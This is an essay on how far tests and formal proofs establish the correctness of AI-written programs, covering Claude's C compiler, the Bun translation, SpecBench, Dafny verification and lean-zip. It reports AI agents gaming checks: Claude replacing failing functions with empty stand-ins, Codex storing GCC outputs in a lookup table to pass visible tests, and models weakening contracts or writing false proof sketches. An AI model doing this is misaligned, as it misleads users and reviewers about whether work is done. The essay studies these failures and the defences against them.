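Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents worked without supervision, so the tests had to guide them. Carlini argues that the tests in such a project must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the model will solve the wrong problem.

The agents made good progress while they had many small tests to divide among themselves. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was a single pass-or-fail test. All 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes.

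Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler, as the reference. His test program had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the test program moved some of those files to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the faulty ones. Different agents could then repair different files. Some files failed only in pairs, and finding those pairs took a further search.

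The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, although it used GCC for one part of the startup code on x86 machines. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including the demanding GCC torture suite.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) later ran the compiler on 299 tests, 150 of them from the torture suite that had already guided its development. The compiler passed 83.3%, failing about 50. Nearly all the failures were among 61 tests with invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject such a program with an error message, but Claude's compiler accepted it. It passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combined several features.

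GCC rejects these invalid programs, so a comparison with GCC on invalid code would have exposed the problem. But the torture suite checks only that correct programs produce correct results, and the kernel is a working program, so neither tests how a compiler handles invalid code. Comparison with a reference compiler such as GCC can reveal errors only on the inputs tested.

Zhao and colleagues describe a compiler of 186,000 lines, built under continuous human supervision, that passes the whole torture suite. This doesn't match Carlini's account. Carlini said Claude would keep changing the code, so Zhao and colleagues may have tested a later version, but that wouldn't explain the disagreement about supervision.

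#### The translation of Bun

Bun had a large test suite before the translation began. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks.

Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, but it took shortcuts. When asked to make the code compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. When the complete test suite first ran on the company's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and eventually the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner also checked that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

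Since then the developers have found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. One was the vanished call inside `debug_assert!`. In another, Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 in the code that stores long file names, which lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently no test did. Testing missed the overflow in the bill splitter for the same reason, because the generator stopped below the size at which the program fails.

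The lower limit also exposed a mistake that let the program go one position past the end of a list. Claude had copied the mistake from the Zig code. Comparing a translation with its original won't reveal a mistake that both contain.

Nineteen known regressions are few for a program of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and other users may still find more regressions. The result also depends on years of earlier work on the tests. According to Willison, the developers of the Ladybird browser also began their AI-assisted move to Rust with a component that already had extensive tests. A newly written program usually has no earlier version or existing test suite to check it against.

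### Mutation testing

Passing a set of tests means little if a faulty program would have passed them too. In mutation testing, a tool plants a small fault in a copy of the program, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and runs the tests on the copy. It repeats this with many faults and reports the share that made at least one test fail. The alterations Lahiri described for checking specifications follow the same idea.

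Suppose a correct bill splitter that uses 64-bit numbers has three test suites, each checking all three requirements. Suite A uses bills of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 cents, each starting from an empty balance file. Suite B uses a thousand random bills of up to a million cents, also starting from an empty file. Suite C is like B, but starts each test from random old balances.

| Planted fault | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
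|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the payment instead of adding it | caught | caught | caught |
| Drops the remainder | missed | caught | caught |
| Overwrites the old balances | missed | missed | caught |
| Stores bills as 32-bit numbers | missed | missed | missed |
| Gives the extra cent to a different member | missed | missed | missed |

The specification leaves open who pays the extra cent, so the program is still correct after the last change and no test should fail. Someone has to sort out such harmless changes by hand, which can take a long time in a large program. The 32-bit fault shows a real gap in the tests, which the friends can fix by generating larger bills. An ordinary tool might not have planted that fault, since most make simple changes such as swapping an operator or deleting a line.

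Mutation testing can alter only code that exists. If the program has no code that connects a refund with its original bill, the tool has nothing to alter there, and the tests may get a perfect score without covering refunds. Claude's C compiler similarly lacked the checks that would have rejected invalid programs.

### What n passing tests say about the failure rate

Testers can sometimes put a number on the evidence from a clean run. If a program fails on a fraction p of real uses, n independent tests drawn from real use all pass with probability

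(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 1%, 300 tests all pass only 4.9% of the time. After 300 clean tests it is therefore hard to believe that the program fails more often than that. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which a clean run has a probability of 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so the bound satisfies

e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

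Three thousand clean tests give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the friends record 500 bills a year, that means at most about one wrong bill every two years, which they can probably tolerate. A company that processes a million bills a day could have a thousand wrong ones daily. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, it needs three million clean tests. The bound also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, so misplacing a cent counts the same as erasing every balance.

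The tests have to resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real entries are refunds, the program gets all of them wrong, and the tests include none. The true failure rate is at least 2%, however many tests pass. Bun's 100 billion fuzzing runs are weak evidence of how often its users will see a failure, because users don't write the kind of text that a fuzzer generates, and most wrong outputs don't cause a crash.

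#### Why the bound fails for code tuned to the tests

The formula assumes that nobody used the tests to write or choose the program. But coding agents usually run the tests, revise the code and repeat until everything passes. If an agent can always reach that point, a clean run is certain whatever the failure rate is, so it provides no evidence about it.

Merely choosing among programs causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose every program that a model writes for some task fails on 10% of real uses, and the friends have 30 tests. One such program passes them all with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a clean run would be fairly good evidence against a failure rate that high. But if the model writes 50 programs and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 30 tests is

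1 − (1 − 0.9³⁰)⁵⁰ ≈ 89%.

The friends will probably find a program with a clean record, and it will still fail on one bill in ten.

Reviewers can get independent evidence about a program by hiding some tests from the agent and running them after the program is finished. If a test fails and the agent sees it and repairs the code, those tests are no longer independent, and a new bound on the program's error rate requires new tests.

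### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

SpecBench measures how large this effect can get. Zhao and colleagues set coding agents 30 tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format to a whole operating-system kernel. For each task the agent receives a description, which states all the requirements, and a set of visible tests that it may run as often as it likes. The visible tests check one feature at a time. A second set, which the agent never sees, checks combinations of the same features. If s is the share of tests passed, the gap is

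Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out).

A program that meets the description passes both sets, and Zhao and colleagues wrote or obtained such a program for every task to make sure this was possible.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the held-out tests were much lower and varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the version of the program to develop further was chosen. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size explained only a modest part of the variation.

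The most extreme case was a C compiler written by OpenAI's Codex. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a hash table. Its 2,900-line program just looked up the stored result for each test program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the hash table version because it had the higher score on the visible tests.

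If the hash table had passed all 46 visible tests, the 3/n formula would have put its failure rate at no more than 6.5%. Mutation testing would also have been misleading. Changing any stored answer makes the test for that program fail, so the tests would have looked excellent.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped records couldn't use columns produced by joining two tables.

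Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. That seems too strong, because the held-out tests are harder and an honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on them. When the agents received some tests of combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that some combinations are simply hard to implement, but whatever the cause, the visible score made the programs look much better than they were.

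Better models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap entirely. Giving the agents more time didn't reliably help. The main experiments used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have stronger successors.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, each requiring a model to change the code so that a set of tests passes. AI companies widely used it to compare their models until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended against it.

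OpenAI examined 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed on them. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions, which amounts to at least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests could explain many of the remaining failures. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which is another way a model can become tuned to the tests, even if no one intends it.

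OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that collection in a similar way, using a procedure that checks the tasks and the models' failed attempts for likely faults in the evaluation.

A faulty test in a benchmark distorts the score. It can do more damage in a team's own project, where an agent that has to make every test pass may change correct code to satisfy the faulty test.

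## Proving that an AI-written program meets its specification

If an agent revises a program until every test passes, the passing tests are poor evidence about how it handles other inputs. A proof, however, covers every input that the specification covers, so it is equally good evidence whether the agent found it on the first attempt or the fiftieth. For example, nobody could have proved that Codex's table of stored answers compiles every C program correctly.

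A program proof treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and shows what must be true of the result. In formal verification, a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of a logic.

### Contracts and loop invariants

The friends' specification already has a precondition, that the group has at least one member. A postcondition states what must be true when the code finishes, for example that the shares add up to the bill. Together they form a contract. Whoever runs the code must ensure that the precondition holds, and the code must then make the postcondition true.

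If the code has no loops, a verifier can go through the statements one at a time and track what each of them changes. Loops are harder because the number of rounds depends on the input. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first round and after every round. Proving a loop correct then takes four steps:

1. The invariant holds before the first round.
2. If the invariant holds before a round, it also holds after that round.
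3. If the invariant holds and the loop has ended, the postcondition is true.
4. The loop does end, because some whole number gets smaller in every round and can't fall below zero.

### A proof for the bill splitter

Write T for the bill in cents and n for the number of people. Dividing T by n gives a quotient q and a remainder r, so T = nq + r and 0 ≤ r < n. The program goes down the list of members and charges q + 1 cents to the first r people and q cents to everyone else. The invariant is that after i shares, their sum is

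i·q + min(i, r).

Before the first round, i and the sum are both zero. The second step has two cases. If i is less than r, the next person pays q + 1, and the sum goes from iq + i to (i+1)q + (i+1). If i is at least r, the next person pays q, and the sum goes from iq + r to (i+1)q + r. Both results fit the formula for i + 1 shares. The loop ends when i equals n, and because r is less than n, the sum is then nq + r, which is T. The number of people still to charge, n − i, falls by one each round, so the loop does end.

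For the restaurant bill, the running sums are 3,334, 6,667 and 10,000. Each share is either q or q + 1, so no two differ by more than a cent. The argument doesn't depend on a particular bill or group size, so it holds for all of them. It fails for the version that drops the remainder, because that version charges everyone q. Its sum ends at nq, so the third step fails whenever r isn't zero.

In Dafny, the proof could look like this:

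```
function Min(a: int, b: int): int {
  if a < b then a else b
}

function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0
  else Sum(s[..|s|-1]) + s[|s|-1]
}

method Split(T: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires n >= 1
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == T
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < |shares| && 0 <= k < |shares|
            ==> shares[j] - shares[k] <= 1
{
  var q, r := T / n, T % n;
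  var i := 0;
  shares := [];
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant |shares| == i
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i
                ==> shares[k] == if k < r then q + 1 else q
    invariant Sum(shares) == i * q + Min(i, r)
  {
    var share := if i < r then q + 1 else q;
    assert (shares + [share])[..i] == shares;
    shares := shares + [share];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines state the contract. The "assert" line is a hint that helps Dafny prove that adding a share to the list does not change the earlier shares. These lines and the invariants have no effect when the program runs.

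Dafny turns the code and its annotations into logical statements and passes them to a solver called Z3. For each statement, Z3 looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it shows that none exist, the statement is proved.

An invariant can be true but too weak for the proof. Without the line stating that i stays between 0 and n, Dafny could establish only that i is at least n when the loop ends. It would have to allow for a state in which i is n + 5 and the shares could add up to more than the bill. The program never reaches such a state, but the remaining annotations would not rule it out.

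The third requirement, on balances, becomes another postcondition. Dafny rejects the version that erased Ben's debt. That version leaves out the old balance, so Dafny would have to prove that every old balance is zero, which it can't do.

Whether the program is correct also depends on the language. In Dafny, −1,000 divided by 3 is −334 with remainder 2, so the program also splits refunds correctly. In C, the same division gives −333 with remainder −1, so a line-by-line copy would refund each person 333 cents and lose the remaining cent. The proof would fail at the first step, since min(0, −1) isn't zero. Dafny's whole numbers also have no upper limit, while a proof about a C program has to show that every sum fits into the computer's integers. The 32-bit version of the bill splitter would fail that check.

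### Solvers, proof assistants and model checkers

Verus verifies Rust programs in roughly the way Dafny verifies programs in its own language, and SPARK does the same for a subset of Ada. In all three tools, the programmer writes contracts and invariants, and a solver fills in the rest of the proof. This saves a lot of writing, but the solver can run out of time on a statement that is true.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author builds a more explicit proof. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) explains that commands called tactics search for the proof, backtracking when they get stuck, and a small, independent program called the kernel checks the finished proof. A bug in a tactic can waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

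The two families have become more alike. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* shows how to prove a loop correct with a tactic that works out most of the required statements automatically, though the person writing the proof still has to supply the invariant.

Many engineers use TLA+ for model checking, which usually examines a design before anyone writes the code. The engineer describes the possible states and steps of a system, and the model checker explores every state the system can reach, within chosen limits on its size. Suppose Ana and Ben record bills on their phones at the same moment. Each phone reads the balances and then writes new ones. The four operations can happen in six orders, and in four of them both phones read before either writes, so one bill disappears. A model checker would find this error immediately, but the proof of the splitting loop would miss it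 because that proof covers only one bill at a time. Model checking the design still leaves the finished code unexamined.

### How a model writes a proof

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, present an agent that writes Dafny programs together with their proofs. It works in a loop:

1. A language model receives the contract and writes a complete program, including invariants and hints.
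2. A simple text check makes sure that every original "requires" and "ensures" clause is still there. It also rejects commands that make Dafny accept a statement without proof, such as "assume".
3. Dafny tries to verify the program. If it fails, it reports which statements it could not prove and where they are.
4. If Dafny accepts the program, a second language model looks for subtler cheating, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.
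5. After a failure at any stage, the first model receives the complaint, its previous attempt and a running summary of lessons from earlier ones, and tries again.

Language models often make confident, false statements, including in proofs, but here they do no harm because Dafny checks the proof. Suppose the model proposes the invariant that the sum after i shares is iq + r. This is correct once the first r people have paid, but if the bill leaves a remainder, it is false before the first round, when the sum is zero. Dafny rejects it and the model tries another, so the friends lose a minute but do not get a false proof.

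The protection covers the steps of the proof but not the statement it proves. A model that can edit the contract can weaken it to make the proof easier. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) guard against this with a contract lock. A person approves the contract, and the software then blocks changes to it and to every definition it relies on. The definitions are locked because weakening a library definition would weaken the contract without changing its text.

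A model can waste a lot of time on a statement it can't prove, which may be false, or true but missing a helpful intermediate fact. Before trying to prove the proposed invariants, Wesselink and colleagues test them by running a Python version of the program on random inputs. They also test for weak invariants by slightly altering the program's state and looking for an altered state that satisfies the invariant before a round but violates it afterwards. In seven cases where every trick for speeding up the solver had failed, these tests showed that the statement was false.

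### Proof-carrying code

The idea that a recipient can trust code without trusting its author is older than language models. George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for programs that an operating system would run inside its kernel. The recipient publishes a policy, and the author sends a program with a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what needs proving, then checks that the attached proof proves it. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program also follows the policy.

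Necula and Lee's early policies mostly concerned memory, much like those of RockSalt and VeriWasm, but the scheme also works with a contract for functional correctness. The friends could write the contract for the splitter, ask any language model for a program and a proof, and accept whatever passes the check without needing to know which model wrote it.

This is practical because checking a proof takes much less time than finding one. Wesselink and colleagues' largest proof, for an algorithm that tests how well connected a network is, took 14 days to develop, and Dafny verifies it in under four minutes on a desktop computer. The Dafny file contains hints instead of a complete proof, so it is not quite proof-carrying code in the original sense. The recipient has to run the solver again and trust it.

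### How often models succeed

Success depends heavily on how much the model has to write. Breen and colleagues used two sets of problems. In DafnyBench, the program and its contract already exist, and the model only has to restore deleted invariants and assertions. In their own collection of 250 programming-contest problems, the model gets a description and a contract and has to write both the program and the proof.

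Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, gave models only a description and the program's interface, so the models also had to write the contract. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, also let a model write contracts, but kept only the tasks whose contracts passed a check against examples. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, tested models whose weights are public, so anyone can run them on their own machines.

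| Study | What the model writes | Model | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues, DafnyBench | Invariants and assertions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | up to 20 | 725 of 782 (92.7%) |
| Breen and colleagues, contest problems | Program and proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 | up to 20 | 141 of 250 (56.4%) |
| Qian and colleagues | Contract, program and proof | Claude Sonnet 5 | repeated repairs | 262 of 400 (65.5%) |
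| Yu and Martins | Contract, program and proof, after filtering | GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.4 for the programs | 3 per proof, 4 versions per task | 49 of 73 (67.1%) |
| Erfan and colleagues | Contract, program and proof | Gemma 4-31B | up to 10 repairs | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The rates aren't comparable because the problems differ. The last one is especially weak evidence. A score of 10 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. That score is also the best result from five settings, and the paper's text and tables disagree in places.

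Progress is easier to see on a fixed set of problems. DafnyBench reported a 68% success rate in 2024, using a simple loop with feedback from Dafny. Gemini 3.1 Pro now does slightly better in a single attempt, and the AxDafny loop adds another 24 percentage points. The vericoding benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether models can generate formally verified programs. On Breen and colleagues' contest problems, GPT-5.5 solved only 11.6% in one attempt, so most of the successes came from the loop. Even with the loop, the agent solved 14 of the 50 hardest problems.

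#### Contracts are the weak point on small programs

Qian and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the verifier accepted the program and the model's contract covered every requirement on a list people had written beforehand. In C, 77 of Claude Sonnet 5's 100 programs passed the verifier, but only 31 of those had a complete contract. When the researchers supplied a good contract instead, the same model and method produced verified programs for 391 of the 400 problems across four languages.

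The comparison probably exaggerates the problem a little, because the automatic scoring gives no credit for a requirement it can't match to the model's wording. Still, on problems of this size, a current model seems able to prove almost any properly stated requirement it is given. More complete contracts can also make the proof harder. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code wrote such contracts for Rust, the number of programs it verified fell from 91 to 60.

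#### A failed proof doesn't mean a wrong program

Yu and Martins had a model write four versions of each program, pairing either loops or recursion (functions that call themselves) with one of two ways of storing lists. All 292 versions passed their tests. After two rounds of repairs, 154 had complete proofs. Of the 138 failures, 62 lacked a proof of only one statement. Yu and Martins completed one of these proofs by hand, adding a few intermediate facts without changing the program.

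Recursive versions verified 84 times out of 146, compared with 70 for loops. The contracts often used recursive definitions, which match the structure of a recursive program, whereas a loop needs an invariant that summarizes everything it has done so far. If a model can't prove one version of the bill splitter, it may be worth asking for a version with a different structure before concluding that the arithmetic is wrong.

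#### Verified programs can be slow

Breen and colleagues also translated verified programs into Python and ran them on the contest's own tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. This is good evidence that the contracts are correct, although a program that runs out of time may stop before it gives a wrong answer.

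The contracts set no limit on running time, so a model trying to produce a proof is better off choosing a simple method, even if it is slow. The translation into Python also slows the program somewhat. A bill splitter that hands out one cent at a time would satisfy the friends' contract, and they wouldn't notice the delay on a dinner bill.

### Proofs about the Monad blockchain

Benchmark problems are self-contained, while most real code depends on other code that keeps changing. Category Labs, the company that develops software for the Monad blockchain, has been proving parts of that software correct since early 2025. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Category Labs describes the work in *Finding Bugs that Frontier Models Miss*.

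The computers that run the Monad blockchain save time by agreeing on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When they accept a transaction, they can check only the sender's balance from three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. If the sender then can't pay the transaction's fee, the software stops, which halts the blockchain. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees. The property to prove is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it is carried out.

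#### From the design to the C++ code

In July 2025, Category Labs proved this in Rocq for a mathematical model of the design. The proof took four person-weeks, nearly all without AI, because AI agents at the time were not good at this work. It exposed a mistake before anyone wrote the code. The design checked only the balance of the person sending a transaction, but on Monad a transaction that Bob sends can trigger a program that spends Alice's money. The corrected design checks every changed account that could later send a transaction.

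The programmers then wrote the C++ code, and it had a bug that the model didn't. Monad carries out transactions in parallel on provisional balances and checks afterwards whether it has to repeat any. Another feature, added just before, had changed the rules for those checks. Its documentation didn't make this clear enough, and the new code didn't account for the change. The code could therefore approve a transaction based on an outdated balance. One computer on the test network crashed. The company fixed the bug long before the public launch, and later proved that the C++ function behaves exactly as the model does. Category Labs believes that this second proof would have caught the bug.

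For proofs about C++, a tool copies the structure of the code into Rocq almost word for word, and a framework called BRiCk defines what each kind of C++ statement does. Another of these proofs exposed a mistake in code that reads two neighboring blocks of data as if they were one. Although the blocks are adjacent in memory, C++ does not define what happens when a program reads past the end of the first, so the compiler may assume this never happens and produce wrong code. In a small demonstration of the same kind of mistake, a function returned 123 when the memory held 0, and the compiler gave no warning.

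Part of the fee check runs in a separate program written in Rust, and nobody has yet proved that part correct. The proof also assumes seven facts about how the rest of the system executes transactions. Category Labs says the release of its proofs is "coming soon", so for now outsiders have to trust much of this.

#### What a model can do with a precise statement

Category Labs asked Claude Opus 4.8 several times to find the C++ bug by reviewing the code, and it never did. The company then gave the model the formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch in ordinary mathematical prose. Claude wrote one, although the statement was false. When asked for a counterexample to the same specification, it found the bug.

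A tired reviewer might have believed the false sketch, but a proof checker would have rejected it. The episode also suggests looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Category Labs reports that agents often need days for a proof in Rocq and may spend days trying to prove a false statement. It now writes the specification, asks the model for counterexamples, corrects the design, and attempts a proof only when the model can't find any more counterexamples. The company warns that it ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

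### What proofs cost, and what breaks them

Erfan and colleagues wrote verified solutions to 60 contest problems by hand, which took about 350 person-hours, or nearly six hours each. Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 published algorithms in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny, with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 doing most of the work. For 19 of them, the first complete proof came within a day of the first saved description of the algorithm. The slowest took 123 days, including weeks when work had stalled. These are calendar days, and the algorithms are famous and were probably in the models' training data. One of the agents' successes also drew on a detailed earlier proof by other researchers.

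Category Labs guesses that its four-week proof would now take less than one week. Its paper *From Invariants to Oracles* adds that models have made both proofs and programs less work to write, but deciding what to prove still takes a lot of work. In a larger project, the proof may not take the most effort. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon spent four years on a verified replacement for the program that decides who may do what in its cloud. Specification, proofs and programming together took a third of the effort, compilation took another third, and testing and validation took the rest.

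A proof also has to be updated when the code changes, because it applies to only one version. Category Labs proved that an early version of Monad's parallel execution gives the same results as carrying out transactions one by one. It simplified the code's memory management for the proof. The code has changed since February 2025, and the company is still adapting the proof to the current version. Until it finishes, the proof does not guarantee anything about the software people use.

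Amazon's experience is more encouraging. Since deploying the verified program in early 2024, its engineers have been able to change it quickly and confidently. Before they add a feature, they can prove that the new specification is compatible with the old one, and then that the new code meets the new specification. AI models may help with this work too. When Category Labs considered letting users choose the size of their reserve, Codex adapted the old model and proved the fee property again with almost no help.

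Proofs that rely on a solver can break even if the program stays the same. The file contains hints, and the solver has to search for the rest of the proof every time. A new version of the solver, or an extra fact in an unrelated part of the file, can change the search so that it runs out of time. Wesselink and colleagues found that statements Dafny could prove separately sometimes failed when it checked the whole file. For one algorithm, 36 statements timed out although the necessary facts were available. Hiding most definitions from the solver and revealing each one only where a step needed it removed every timeout and cut the solver's work by about 93%.

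Proofs in Lean and Rocq are less vulnerable to this because they spell out more of the steps, but they can still break when a library renames or restates a fact they use. With either kind of proof, the friends would see the same error message whether an update had broken the proof of their bill splitter or a model had introduced a real mistake while rewriting the program.

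## What a correctness proof leaves unproved

A proof covers only the statement proved and the code that statement refers to, even if it still passes after every update. Claude Code wrote most of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved its central property, but fuzzing found two serious bugs outside what the proof covered.

### lean-zip and its main theorem

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and countless programs contain it. In February 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean at the nonprofit that develops it, had Claude convert zlib to Lean. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, dates the project from February 19 to April 22 and counts about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged changes.

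de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the procedure. He created Lean, so he is hardly neutral. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, then ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. An optimized version, with a proof that it behaves like the readable one, was to follow. Claude had little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving.

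The main theorem covers all data d of less than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level ℓ:

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

De Moura called the size limit an artifact of the way Claude built the proof. Claude had limited the number of steps, and one gibibyte was small enough for the proof to work. He expected such limits to disappear as models improved. Lean's (2026) presentation from June already has a more flexible version, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for all data that fit within it.

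#### Two functions that do nothing

Suppose "compress" and "decompress" both return their input unchanged. The equation decompress(compress(x)) = x then holds for all data, but the library never makes the data smaller.

Requiring the output to follow the published format is better than requiring it to be smaller than the input, because no program can shorten every file and still recover all of them. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so two of the originals would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor could return only one of them. The do-nothing pair would fail zlib's tests, so lean-zip is a real compression library, but the main theorem alone doesn't establish that.

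#### Files from elsewhere, time and memory

The theorem covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself compressed. People mostly decompress files they got from someone else. A decompressor could reject every valid file made by another program and still satisfy the theorem, and it could do anything with a damaged or malicious file.

The equation also doesn't cover time or memory. A decompressor that took a century would satisfy it, and so might one that fills the computer's memory when it opens a zip bomb, a small file that expands to an enormous size. The caller's limit in the June version is a sensible defense against zip bombs, but this theorem covers only data within the limit. Guaranteeing that the program stops safely at the limit requires a separate theorem.

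People can prove properties of this kind if they think to state them. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. An attacker who measures the time can learn about the key, and ordinary tests won't reveal the problem. An attempt to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would fail, and so expose the problem.

### The bugs outside the proof

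kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, set a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours, or 105.8 million runs in all, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modeled on known attacks on zlib.

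The search found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two faults that a 156-byte ZIP file can trigger. The header of a ZIP archive states how much compressed data the archive contains. lean-zip's archive parser requested that amount of data without comparing it with the size of the file. If the header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program ran out of memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program checks the header first.

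The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for jobs such as managing memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 for its own records. The largest number that fits in the header is 2⁶⁴ − 1, which gives

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23.

That is too large for a 64-bit number, so the result wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, so anything past the end could overwrite other data in memory. The same kind of overflow turned a large bill negative in the 32-bit bill splitter. The Lean bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 11, 2026, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote about it.

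The theorem covered neither the archive parser nor the Lean runtime. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, although kirancodes at first describes the stripped-down library as "purely the verified code". The runtime is a deeper problem because every Lean program needs it and the proofs assume that it works.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

The runtime is only one layer of lean-zip's trusted base.

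**Axioms and definitions.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a false one can make any statement provable. Definitions determine what a theorem means. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library, two of them in the mathematical specification. The library's makers had just written that no bugs had turned up in the verified code. The two sides are in a bitter dispute, part of which may be about whether a specification counts as verified code.

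**The proof checker** has to reject every invalid proof. De Moura wants it to be a few thousand lines long, so that people can audit all of it. A small checker can still contain mistakes, and Lean's developers fixed several serious ones in July and August 2026.

A correctness theorem in Lean is about functions as Lean's logic defines them, but the computer runs machine code produced by the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the two can differ, using a function that extracts part of a text. If the function is given an extremely large position and a length of one byte, its logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

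Normally this would affect only running programs, but Lean's `native_decide` command proves a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits used it to prove that the piece wasn't empty, and Lean's ordinary evaluator to prove that it was empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a few more lines gave a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, while the real proof that Anthropic had Lean check runs to 13 million lines.

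Some projects rely on a translator other than Lean's compiler. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, has its own translator, so its guarantee depends on that translator being correct. Amazon uses the library in one of its cloud services.

Bugs in **the runtime and supporting libraries** can affect the checker as well as the finished program. Lean's runtime counts how many places use an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. Lean's (2026) notes on version 4.33.1 describe how that count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The official checker, which uses the same runtime, could then read memory that no longer belonged to the object, and an attacker could exploit this to prove a false statement. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, could also cause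 Lean to produce wrong results in rare cases.

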